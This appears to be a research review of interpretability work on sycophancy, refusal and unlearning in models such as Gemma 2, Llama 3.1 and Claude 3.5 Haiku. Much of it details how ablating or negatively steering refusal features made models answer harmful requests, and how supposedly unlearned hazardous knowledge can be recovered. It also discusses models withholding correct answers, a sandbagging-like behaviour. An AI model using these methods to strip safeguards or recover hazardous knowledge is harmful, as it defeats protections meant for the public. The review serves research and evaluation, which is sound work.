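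In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026; not the O'Brien team that steered Phi-3 Mini) change the model's weights rather than its activity. They use SAEs and linear probes to find the 3 percent of MLP neurons that best predict sycophancy. Then they fine-tune the model to be less sycophantic, masking updates to all other neurons. They hope to avoid the side effects of fine-tuning the whole model and to need much less training data.

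Retraining has a practical advantage over ablation when a neuron helps the model both to flatter and to follow a conversation. Deleting the neuron damages both abilities, while retraining can reduce the flattery and preserve the other. But because retraining can change what neurons do, it is a poor test of whether the original model's sycophancy depended on them. The retrained neurons may have learned to counteract sycophancy that arises elsewhere, much as a negative clamp on one feature can cancel the contribution of another.

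Retraining a random 3 percent of neurons would show whether it matters which neurons are selected, and is the closest equivalent here to a random-feature control. If the model became just as honest, the improvement would be due to fine-tuning itself rather than the choice of neurons. A researcher would have to set the selected neurons to zero before any retraining to find out whether the original model depended on them.

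### Less sycophancy or just less agreement

All of these methods need a way to measure sycophancy, but the most common measures don't distinguish a less sycophantic model from one that simply disagrees more. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, while in genuine agreement it repeats a true one. Sycophantic praise is flattery of the user, like the praise that an amplified feature produced in Claude 3 Sonnet. An intervention that made a model contrary would reduce both kinds of agreement, yet it would pass a test made up only of false claims.

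Suppose a model agrees with 60 of 100 false claims and 95 of 100 true ones. One intervention lowers these figures to 30 and 94, and another lowers them to 30 and 65. Both halve sycophantic agreement, but only the first makes the model better at telling true claims from false ones, since it widens the gap between the figures from 35 to 64. The second leaves the gap at 35 and makes the model disagree more often with true and false claims alike.

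*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tests Llama 3 8B Instruct on both sides of each topic. Buchan steered the model against sycophancy with a standard method, using the difference between its average activity on two groups of examples as the steering direction. The steering also reduced the model's agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round.

Buchan found that the model represents sycophantic and genuine agreement in geometrically distinct subspaces, but the steering direction overlaps equally with both. For example, if s and g are perpendicular directions of length 1 for sycophantic and genuine agreement, the direction halfway between them is v = (s + g)/√2, and v·s = v·g ≈ 0.71. Subtracting 10v then lowers the activity along s and along g by about 7 each. Subtracting any multiple of v changes both equally, whereas subtracting a multiple of s would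 leave the activity along g unchanged.

So a more selective intervention may be possible. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* argues that the behaviors are causally separable. This is compatible with Buchan's result, because Buchan tested only one way of computing the direction. A random-feature control would not have revealed the problem. It can show that an effect is specific to a direction, but this direction may be quite specific to agreement and still be unsuitable for removing sycophancy.

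The same doubt applies to several of the measures that Sun and colleagues used. In their yes-or-no exam questions, the user's answer is always wrong, so "yes" always counts as sycophantic. In the yes-or-no version of the forum posts, human readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong. Amplifying addressivity raised the share of "yes" answers in the instruction-tuned Gemma by 36 percentage points, but the test can't show whether the model became more sycophantic or just more likely to say "yes". Their test of whether a model abandons its answers starts only from correct ones, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. Adding cases where the user is right, and cases where the model's first answer is wrong, would settle this.

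For S&P Top-K, the problem starts with the classifier's training examples. In the photographs, the "human" part canceled because both groups showed people. Likewise, a sycophancy axis can spare honest agreement only if the non-sycophantic examples include plenty of it. If those examples mostly show the model contradicting the user, the classifier can do well by detecting any agreement, and projecting out its axis would make the model less likely to agree that the Earth is round.

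## Refusal features in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers have removed refusal more successfully than any other safety-related behavior. Chat models refuse plainly harmful requests nearly every time, and several experiments have stopped a large share of these refusals by deleting a small part of the model's activity. The strength of this evidence depends on what the models did instead of refusing, which a simple count of refusals doesn't measure. An answer that doesn't refuse may be helpful, evasive or incoherent.

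### One direction or many

Much of this research starts from a 2024 result obtained without using an SAE. Andy Arditi and colleagues computed a single direction by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Projecting that direction out made several chat models answer requests they normally refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

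Joad and colleagues tested how far this generalizes, using their eleven refusal directions. Each comes from a different kind of refusal, such as refusing to write hate speech, to answer incomplete questions or to go along with the idea that the model is a person. Most pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers projected out one direction at a time and measured what share of refusals stopped on a common set of prompts. Removing a direction for one kind of refusal stopped 0 to 14 percent of refusals in Gemma 2 9B and 14 to 39 percent in Llama 3 8B. Removing the best direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 81 percent in Gemma and 70 percent in Llama.

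Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core but also have parts of their own. In Gemma, the best mixed direction stopped 97 percent of refusals on grounds such as safety and content policy, but only 41 percent of refusals where the request was incomplete, unanswerable or beyond the model's abilities. The second group must therefore depend partly on something this direction doesn't capture.

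The failures of the narrower directions are harder to interpret, because a direction that fails may be a poor estimate of one that would have worked. The researchers built two of their directions for Gemma from the same dataset, each with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. One stopped 2 percent of refusals and the other stopped 76 percent, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

Joad and colleagues looked for the common core by ranking SAE features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, 893 features were among the top 1,000 for all eleven kinds of refusal. This probably overstates the overlap, because only about 90 of this SAE's 16,384 features are active on a typical token, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly differ between the two groups of prompts. The paper doesn't report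 what happens to refusal when the shared features are ablated.

### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, did ablate features in the same model. They compared harmful requests, questions about the model itself (such as "What is your system prompt?") and ordinary factual questions. For each of the first two groups, they ranked the layer 20 features by how much more active they were on that group than on the ordinary questions, then set the top 250 to zero.

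| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about itself refused | Ordinary questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 for harmful requests | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 for questions about itself | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| 250 at random | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The most convincing part of this result is that each removal mainly affected its own kind of refusal. If the ablations had just damaged the model's general ability to refuse, both kinds should have become less common. Each set of 250 features is therefore a better control for the other than the random features are, because only one or two of 250 random features will be active on average, and removing them changes very little.

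The random features still help check whether refusals dropped because the edit discarded the SAE's reconstruction error. Khindkar and Povarova replaced the model's activations with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which leaves out whatever the SAE fails to capture. If they did the same in the random condition, this loss can't explain the drop in refusals.

The experiment used only about 20 prompts of each kind, so the fall from 100 to 55 percent amounts to nine prompts. The model still refused the other eleven harmful requests without these 250 features at this layer, but the features were necessary, at least as a group, for the usual refusal of the nine that changed.

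Khindkar and Povarova also tested whether the same features are sufficient to cause refusals. On 50 ordinary questions, they clamped each set to the average values its features take during refusals. The model refused 8 questions with one set and 7 with the other, but none in 150 trials with random features. Some of the refusals were absurd. With the harmful-request features clamped, for example, the model declined to explain how to learn Spanish because this was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

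In the experiments on flattery and deception, amplification usually appeared to have a larger effect than removal. Here, removing the features stopped 45 percent of refusals of harmful requests, while turning them on produced refusals of only 16 percent of ordinary questions. This is probably partly because Khindkar and Povarova set the features to their normal values, rather than several times their maximum. Refusal may also require other signals that are present in a harmful request but absent from an ordinary question, such as one about learning Spanish. If so, removing one required signal would stop a refusal, but adding that signal alone would usually not cause one.

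### When a refusal turns into a deflection

The refusal rates in the table come from a program that looks for particular phrases. Khindkar and Povarova also used GPT-4o mini to sort the answers into formal refusals (such as "I cannot"), deflections (which avoid the request without openly refusing it), and neither.

| Prompts | Features removed | Formal refusal | Deflection | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
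| Harmful requests | none | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests | 250 for harmful requests | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Questions about itself | none | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Questions about itself | 250 for questions about itself | 40% | 50% | 10% |

For questions about the model itself, the removal mostly changed how the model declined to answer. The phrase count fell by 65 percentage points, but answers that neither refused nor deflected increased by only 10 points, or two answers out of 20. The judge's average rating of how far the answers complied, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose by only 0.20 (95 percent confidence interval −0.15 to 0.55), so compliance may not have changed.

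Answers to harmful requests became more compliant in substance, but by less than they appear to when judged by refusal phrases alone. Average compliance rose by 0.85, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.50. The judge rated five of the 20 answers as neither refusing nor deflecting, while nine contained no refusal phrase.

Another experiment shows that the decision to refuse and the language of refusal are closely connected. Khindkar and Povarova computed a direction for harmful requests from differences in average activity, and added it while the model answered questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the questions, but gave different reasons. Words and phrases about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 when the researchers added a random direction of the same size. When asked for its safety guidelines, for example,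 the model began to talk about not assisting in illegal activities. The list of counted words also includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals.

The effect of removing the harmful-request features also depended on the layer. At layer 9, removing them had almost no effect. At layer 31, it raised compliance with harmful requests about as much as at layer 20, but it also raised compliance with questions about the model itself. The layer 9 features have labels about step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while the layer 31 features have labels about apologies and safety warnings. The layer 31 features may therefore have more to do with writing a refusal than with recognizing a harmful request, which would explain why removing them affects both kinds of request. Even with the layer 31 features removed, most answers to harmful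 requests were still formal refusals, and some became third-person warnings that the request was dangerous.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar mixture in a small model. It used an SAE to break the model's refusal direction into features, most of which concern tone, such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one feature produces the opening word "As", and that feature carries the direction's causal effect. A language model generates each word based on the ones before it, so a feature that controls the first word may affect the whole answer without being involved in how the model judges the request.

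The gap between wording and substance also appears when researchers remove MLP activations instead of SAE features. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports that removing 0.1 percent of MLP activations reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 90 to 34 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 86 to 18 percent in Llama 3.1 70B. But on a scale from 0 (refused) to 1 (complied), the Llama models' scores rose by an average of only 6 percent, compared with 31 percent for the Qwen models. The paper describes the new answers as coherent and useful, which fits the Qwen results better than the Llama results. Many of the Llama models' answers apparently stopped refusing without giving much of what the prompt asked for.

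### Twenty features per prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of features that would stop a refusal. They narrowed the search to features whose directions resemble the single refusal direction. From these they chose 20 for each prompt, using integrated gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the first word of the answer. The first word doesn't reliably show whether the whole answer will be a refusal, so they then tested the features on complete answers.

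Researchers multiplied the refusal features' activations by a negative number, so an activation of 2 became −2 in Llama 3.1 8B and −6 in Gemma 2 2B. As in the secret-word experiment on Qwen3-4B, this changes only active features, but it goes well beyond removing them, which would set their activations to zero. Both models then gave harmful answers to prompts from three benchmarks. This is strong evidence that a few features can control whether a model refuses a given prompt, but weaker evidence that refusal depends on them.

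The researchers also chose the features using the same prompts they tested them on, because they wanted to understand individual refusals. The result shows that many prompts each have a small set of features that controls refusal, but not that any one set of 20 features controls refusal in general.

Yeo and colleagues judged whether an answer was harmful using a classifier that checks whether it does what the request asked. Their examples show that counting refusal phrases isn't enough, because an answer can contain no refusal and still not give the user what they asked for. When they turned the features down too far, Llama answered one request by repeating the word "the". It answered a question about starting an illegal business with general advice about starting a legal one. Phrase matching works better on less unusual text. Joad and colleagues tested it on answers that human raters agreed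 about and found that it matched the raters 90 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for a trained classifier.

The next table shows what the interventions cost in accuracy on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | Gemma 2 2B, ARC | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.2% | 73.7% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
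| Single refusal direction projected out | 59.8% | 69.4% | 84.4% | 81.1% |
| 20 chosen features turned down | 60.1% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| 20 features chosen by activation difference | 23.2% | 63.1% | 82.8% | 78.9% |

Turning down the chosen features lowered exam scores less than removing the single direction did in Gemma, but more in Llama, which lost 4.1 points on ARC. These losses are small compared with Phi-3 Mini's when a refusal feature was amplified. The choice of features matters a lot. When Yeo and colleagues picked the features that differed most in activation between harmful and harmless prompts, Gemma lost 39 points in math (last row). Khindkar and Povarova also ranked features by a difference in activation but report no exam scores, so their ablations may have done damage that wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

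### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

A model could stop refusing because it no longer recognizes that a request is harmful, or because it recognizes the harm but doesn't act on it. Yeo and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes. They chose features for seven kinds of harmful request, such as fraud and physical harm, and separated the features that mattered for all seven from those that mattered only for some. They call the common features refusal features. There were 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, with labels about things like caution and approval. They call the rest harm features, because these seem to represent particular harmful topics.

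Turning down the harm features reduced the activation of the refusal features by 48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama. Turning down random feature sets 100 times as large reduced it by only 5 and 19 percent. So the harm features help turn on the refusal features. But in Llama, turning down the harm features mostly failed to stop refusals, while turning down the refusal features worked much better. Half of the usual signal may be enough for a refusal, or other harm features may make up for those turned down.

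Yeo and colleagues also measured refusal features without editing the model's activity, comparing harmful requests in disguised wording with plain versions of the same requests. When the model complied with the disguised request, the refusal features were 73 percent less active in Gemma and 40 percent less active in Llama than on the plain version. When the model refused anyway, the differences were only 18 and 10 percent. This is a correlation, but it avoids pushing features to unnatural values, and it suggests that the refusal features matter at their ordinary strengths.

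### Zero ablation and the features that were off

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), a team with many of the same members, used zero ablation on the same two models. They set features to zero and kept the reconstruction error. Before any ablation, Gemma 2 2B answered 4 of the 861 harmful prompts they tested, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 71.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
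|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a harmful answer after ablation | 33% | 70% |
| Different features used, across all prompts | 2,538 | 110 |
| Prompts with a harmful answer after ablating random active features | 5 prompts | none |

This is the best evidence that refusal depends on identifiable SAE features. The intervention actually removes the features, a classifier checked that the answers were harmful, and the random control features were active on the same prompts and equal in number to the chosen ones. The chosen features could have been more strongly active, so removing them may have been a larger edit, but the difference in results is very large.

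The evidence is about groups of features, which are much larger in Gemma than in Llama. Refusal in Llama seems to depend on a fairly small set of features. In Gemma, the researchers used thousands of features and still failed to stop refusals on two thirds of the prompts. They tried at most 200 features per layer in Gemma, so a wider search might have succeeded more often. For the prompts that Gemma still refused, the experiment shows only that the features they tried were not necessary for refusal.

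Few of the features have labels that mention harm. The researchers sorted the 110 Llama features by label and put 22 under punctuation, 7 under harm, violence or safety, 7 under sexual themes and 59 under miscellaneous. In another test, human raters read the labels and example texts for a sample of features and guessed which kinds of harmful request would activate them. Their guesses matched the features' activations only 13 percent of the time. A keyword search for refusal features, like the one used in the experiments on deception in Llama 3.3 70B, would have missed most of these features.

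Prakash and colleagues then found that many of the features whose ablation seemed to matter, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts in question. Leaving these features out of the ablation reduced the number of prompts with a harmful answer from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though zeroing an inactive feature should do nothing.

Their explanation is that inactive features switch on once others are removed, and help preserve the refusal. They call this a hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. If they are right, an experimenter who ablates only the features active at the start can underestimate what the model can do without them, because replacements appear during the run.

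Amplifying the inactive features supports this explanation in Gemma, which then refused to answer a question about the benefits of meditation and called meditation illegal. Amplifying them in Llama produced only broken text containing the word "no".

Another reason the explanation is less convincing for Llama is that about three quarters of its inactive features switched on at the special tokens around the prompt, nearly all of them at the token that marks the beginning of the text. In models like Llama, a token can use information only from the tokens before it, so activity at the first token is the same whatever the user asks. Features that switch on there can't be reacting to a harmful request. Their activation is more likely a side effect of ablating other features at that token, and zeroing them may help mainly by limiting the damage.

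Ablating features damaged Llama considerably. Prakash and colleagues measured how well each model predicts ordinary text, using cross-entropy loss, where lower is better. On the Pile, a varied collection of text, projecting out the single refusal direction left Llama's loss at 2.46, while ablating features raised it to 3.35. They call the loss from feature ablation slightly higher, but if they used natural logarithms, as is usual, the increase is like going from a choice among 12 equally likely tokens to a choice among nearly 30. In Gemma, the loss rose only from 3.40 to 3.55. The removal that stopped the most refusals therefore also did the most harm to the model, although ablating random features evidently didn't stop refusals by doing harm.

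Removing a direction can also damage a model's other abilities. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), intervening on every earlier component of Phi-4 Mini lowered its score by 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 on GSM8K. Intervening only on the parts that matter most for refusal had the same effect on behavior and kept both scores within 2 points of the original. Much of the damage from the broader intervention was therefore avoidable and unrelated to the loss of refusal.

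### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the answers it withheld

In all of these experiments, someone has to judge whether a free-form answer is a refusal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment that avoids this judgment by using multiple-choice questions. Anthropic presents it as preliminary work, comparable to results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, correctly answered all 129 two-option questions the researchers gave it. When they added a statement before each question suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 percent. They then steered a single feature negatively, which raised accuracy to 93 percent.

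With two options, random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Haiku was already at that level before steering, so general disruption could not have raised its accuracy to 93 percent. Steering must have restored the model's ability to use its knowledge, or at least given it some reliable way to pick the right option. The sandbagging experiment on Llama 3.3 70B is harder to interpret, because steering that only made the model's answers random would have looked like a partial recovery.

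Haiku still seemed to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In 93 percent of cases, a feature that is active on correct answers remained more active on the correct option than on the wrong one. The harmful statements did not affect the base model, which scored 100 percent. The behavior therefore appeared in later training, although the parts it relies on may have existed earlier.

### How one feature blocks the right answer

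The mechanism runs through the model's attention heads. At each token, a head computes a query, which represents what it is looking for, and compares it with a key from every earlier token. The dot product of query and key is the attention score, and the head copies most from the tokens with the highest scores. Queries and keys both come from the model's activity, which is roughly a sum of features, so the score is roughly a sum over pairs of features:

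score = Σ qₐ · k_b · M_ab

qₐ is the activation of feature a at the token the head attends from, k_b is the activation of feature b at the earlier token, and M_ab is a fixed number for that head. The pair increases the head's attention to the earlier token if M_ab is positive and decreases it if M_ab is negative.

When Haiku answers a normal multiple-choice question, some attention heads attend to the correct option and carry its letter forward, because a query feature for needing a multiple-choice answer interacts positively with a key feature for correct answers. When the user has announced a harmful purpose, a second interaction interferes with this. A query feature that Anthropic calls "refuse and redirect", because it is active on texts where the assistant detects harm and offers an alternative, interacts negatively with key features for detecting harm. This interaction was 3.4 standard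 deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The same refusal feature had almost no interaction with the feature for correct answers, so it doesn't suppress correctness directly.

As an invented example, suppose the normal pair adds 4 to the correct option's score and 1 to the wrong option's. If the harm pair subtracts 4 from the correct option's score and 0.5 from the wrong one's, the totals are 0 and 0.5, so the head attends slightly more to the wrong option. Setting the refusal feature to zero would remove the harm pair and restore the scores to 4 and 1.

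On this account, accuracy fell to about half instead of to zero because the two signals compete and the scores end up close together, so sometimes one option wins and sometimes the other. The researchers also looked at where the heads were attending and found that they often never selected the correct answer. This rules out a simple alternative, in which the heads select the correct answer and a later part of the model swaps it for the wrong one.

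Turning down the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not consistently help, though it should have. Turning the same feature up on the wrong option worked better and raised accuracy to 81 percent, although it required steering at more layers. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over several features and layers, while the refusal feature combines them. The reconstruction error also interacts with the refusal feature in ways the researchers haven't worked out. In Llama 3.1 8B, Yeo and colleagues similarly found that turning down features for harmful topics had much less effect than turning down the refusal features.

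The steered feature comes from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features across several layers at once. The intervention was negative steering rather than ablation, and this matters because steering can push the refusal feature below zero. If it does, the feature's product with the negative M_ab becomes positive, and the heads attend more to options that look harmful. In the invented example, reversing the feature's sign would give the correct option a score of 8 and the wrong one 1.5. Haiku might then choose the correct option partly because it looks more harmful, not only because the feature has stopped suppressing it.

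Anthropic found the same result when it steered only the query side of some middle-layer heads, which is good evidence that the effect works through attention. But it doesn't report steering unrelated features for comparison. It also doesn't report a run with the feature set to exactly zero, which would show whether the recovery depended on steering the feature past zero.

Either way, the substance of the answer changed, because the model had no polite phrase to drop and could not deflect. It is less clear how far the mechanism extends beyond two-option questions. Anthropic found that the same refusal feature interacts negatively with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, where the model tends to recommend a doctor instead of attempting a diagnosis. It saw a similar pattern when a user asked for a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. Anthropic has not yet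 reported whether suppressing the feature changes the model's answers in those cases.

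## Knowledge features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3: whether removal erases or silences

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers to users who said they had a harmful purpose, although it could still tell the right options from the wrong ones. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know the right one. The same problem arises in unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous. Several groups have tried to do this by suppressing SAE features. If an output disappears after such an edit, the model may have lost the knowledge behind it, or only the tendency to express it.

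### Biology features in two small Gemma models

In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested the first-generation Gemma 2B and its successor, Gemma 2 2B. They used 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from the WMDP benchmark. Gemma 2B answered 44 percent correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. To find the questions the model could reliably answer, the researchers asked each one with its four options in all 24 possible orders. Gemma 2B answered only 172 questions correctly in every order.

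The researchers then picked a feature from the middle of Gemma 2B that responds to text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Their example question asks what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct answer, A, mentions selective pressure, and the feature was active mainly on the words of that answer. They clamped the feature to a chosen value wherever it was active and left it unchanged elsewhere.

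| Clamp value | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | hardly changed |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |

Accuracy on unrelated exam questions did not fall at any value down to −30. The biology features were better targets than randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. Changing some of the random features had no effect, and changing others altered the answer but did a lot of damage elsewhere.

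Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. The table supports this, but only for one feature and one question in the older model. The result is unsurprising, since a fact seldom depends on a single component. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

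Gemma 2B clearly didn't need this feature to answer the question. Clamping the feature at −20 goes well beyond removing it. Because the feature is active on the text of option A, the clamp may have made the model process that option as if it were about something other than selective pressure, and so not choose it. In that case, the model's knowledge about bats and antibiotics could be intact.

The results from reordering the options are mixed. With the feature clamped, the model got 19 of the 24 orders wrong, close to the 18 expected from guessing, which looks like lost knowledge. But in the original order it was almost certain of C, so it was not simply undecided. Farrell and colleagues distinguish between destroying information, which should leave a model guessing, and exchanging it for something else, which should make the model consistently wrong. They leave open which is easier or more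 desirable. Across other features and questions, the model got between 2 and 24 orders wrong.

### Many features at once, and a rival method

To suppress more of the subject, the researchers moved to Gemma 2 2B and clamped 10, 20 or 50 features together. They chose features that were often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely active on Wikipedia articles. The clamp values ran from −1 to −100, so this comparison doesn't show whether setting a whole group to zero would have worked.

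The comparison method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), retrains the model's weights at three layers so that its activity is distorted on hazardous texts and normal on Wikipedia text. Both methods could reduce the biology scores by similar amounts. Clamping did more harm to scores on unrelated questions about subjects such as history and geography, but less harm to the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Clamping 10 features harmed those predictions less than clamping 20 or 50.

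RMU is a doubtful standard for erasure, though. Farrell and colleagues cite an experiment in which Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai projected a single direction out of an RMU-trained model's activations and recovered a significant fraction of the supposedly lost knowledge. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU works partly by training the model to detect hazardous prompts and then add a large vector that drowns out its normal activations.

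Clamping SAE features could work in the same way, with the encoder detecting biology and the large negative push disrupting whatever the model does next. To test this, Farrell and colleagues kept the biology features as triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma 2 2B, this substantially reduced the unlearning and damaged text prediction more, so the biology directions themselves mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, the random directions worked just as well. The biology features in that model may have only detected the subject, with the push disrupting the model's output without erasing its knowledge of biology.

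The researchers also point out that clamping doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge is still in the model. They suggest that clamping could still be useful when people can reach a model only through a company's servers. Anyone with a copy of the weights could run the model without the clamp.

### Later work on unlearning with SAEs

Two later papers, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), present methods that suppress features only when the subject comes up. The second paper attributes the earlier side effects to imprecise interventions. Its method selects features by a statistical estimate of how much they matter for the unwanted text, and uses a classifier to decide for each input whether to intervene. The paper reports that this significantly improves unlearning. This addresses Farrell and colleagues'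 complaint about side effects, but switching an intervention on and off leaves the knowledge in the model and only makes it harder to reach.

Other researchers use SAE features to decide how to change the weights. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025) retrains a model so that the unwanted subject produces activity in directions chosen to be irrelevant to that subject. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2026) also aim for a lasting change, and note that most SAE methods act only while the model runs. A user can't switch off a change to the weights, but such a change doesn't necessarily erase the knowledge, as RMU shows.

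In a course project, *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, ablating one Harry Potter feature in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, without using negative values, significantly reduced the model's performance on questions about the books. After the last layer, a model does almost nothing except turn its activity into probabilities for the next word. The ablation therefore came too late to change what the earlier layers had computed about Harry Potter, and could only affect how much of it reached the output.

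### One French feature in Gemma 3

Knowledge is easier to separate from output with languages than with biology questions, because a model can read French without writing it, while a biology answer has to serve as evidence of both. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (ICML 2026) suppressed features in Gemma 3 that respond to a single language and measured the model's ability to produce, comprehend and translate that language.

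The three abilities put French at different ends of a task:

| Task | Model must read French | Model must write French |
|---|---|---|
| Answer an English question in French | no | yes |
| Answer an English question about a French passage | yes | no |
| Translate English into French | no | yes |
| Translate French into English | yes | no |

A model that had lost its knowledge of French would fail all four tasks, while one that had lost only the ability or tendency to write French would fail just the first and third. Translation is especially useful because both directions involve the same two languages and much the same content, so general damage would not easily explain a difference in performance between them.

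Suppressing one French feature stopped Gemma 3 from producing French but left its comprehension of French and its MMLU score intact. The paper concludes that understanding French and being inclined to write it depend on different mechanisms. It calls the intervention shallow because suppression works by "biasing what the model says, not changing what the model knows".

For this feature, the conclusion is well supported, since the model still understood French after the edit that stopped it from writing French. It is less clear how far the feature is necessary for writing French, because the paper uses "ablating" and "suppressing" for the same operation, without making clear whether the feature was set to exactly zero or to a negative value. Zero would be much better evidence of necessity. The intact MMLU score is limited evidence that nothing else broke. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues),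 which tried to switch off hidden behaviors in 16 models by steering, warns that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. MMLU requires only a letter, so it might not reveal whether the model's English prose had also become worse.

Earlier experiments on language features mostly measured language production. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) reports that changing one feature at one layer can switch the language of a model's output, with up to 90 percent success. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating a language's two most specific features made several models much worse at predicting text in that language, with far less effect on other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several French features together damaged French more than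 their separate effects would suggest.

The second paper describes its result as the loss of a specific language capability, but predicting the next word of a French text tests production. A model whose comprehension of French was intact would also score badly if it favored English words. The Gemma 3 result suggests that at least part of the loss could come from such a shift toward English.

The structure of multilingual models offers a likely explanation. According to *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), early layers handle the surface of each language, middle layers represent meaning largely independently of language, and late layers specialize again to generate a particular language. If the French feature belongs to the late layers, removing it leaves the processing in the early and middle layers intact. Removing a feature from an earlier layer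 might have a different effect, so the result doesn't show that every SAE intervention is shallow.

*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which studies where Gemma 3 4B determines the language and the content of an answer, notes that comprehension may also rely partly on the reconstruction error, which edits to features cannot change.

### Unlearned models that still have the answers

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic examined publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They found that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, even though retraining a model's weights is a more drastic step than clamping a feature.

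The researchers compared the unlearned models' answers and internal activity with those of the originals. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the main check on the answers. In the usual test, a model picks the letter of one of four options, and some unlearned models did little better than guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the text of each answer. Most of the unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, while guessing would do so on only a quarter of them. In some of the models, restoring the original activity of a small number of neurons also made suppressed answers rank first again.

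The second finding is more informative because restoring a few neurons could hardly put back knowledge that the rest of the network no longer held, whereas a model might rank an answer first because of clues in its wording. Shone and Dunlap say the unlearning that generalizes best resembles a backdoor, in which certain input triggers a change in behavior. Farrell and colleagues suspected something similar of their own clamps in Gemma 2B.

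In 2024, Deeb and Roger devised a test that doesn't require looking inside the model. An attacker gets some of the facts the model was supposed to have forgotten, retrains the model on them, and then asks about other supposedly forgotten facts that nobody could work out from the first set. If the model answers correctly, it must have kept those other facts all along. According to 新智元, accuracy on the second set returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning.

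Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models that appeared to have forgotten something on standard tests could still reveal it in response to different questions and strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3 percent of tests, though typical rates may be much lower.

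### From French to deception

None of these unlearning experiments involved lying, so we can only infer what they imply about a "deception" feature. To lie, a model needs some representation of the truth, something that inclines it to mislead the listener, and a way to put the false claim into words. A feature labeled "deception" might contribute to any of these, or only to understanding stories about liars. If it works like the French feature, removing it could stop the model from stating the lie but leave intact the representation that led to it. The model might then mislead in other ways, for example by changing the subject or saying something true that gives a false impression. When researchers removed refusal features from Gemma 2 9B, some of its refusals similarly turned into deflections.

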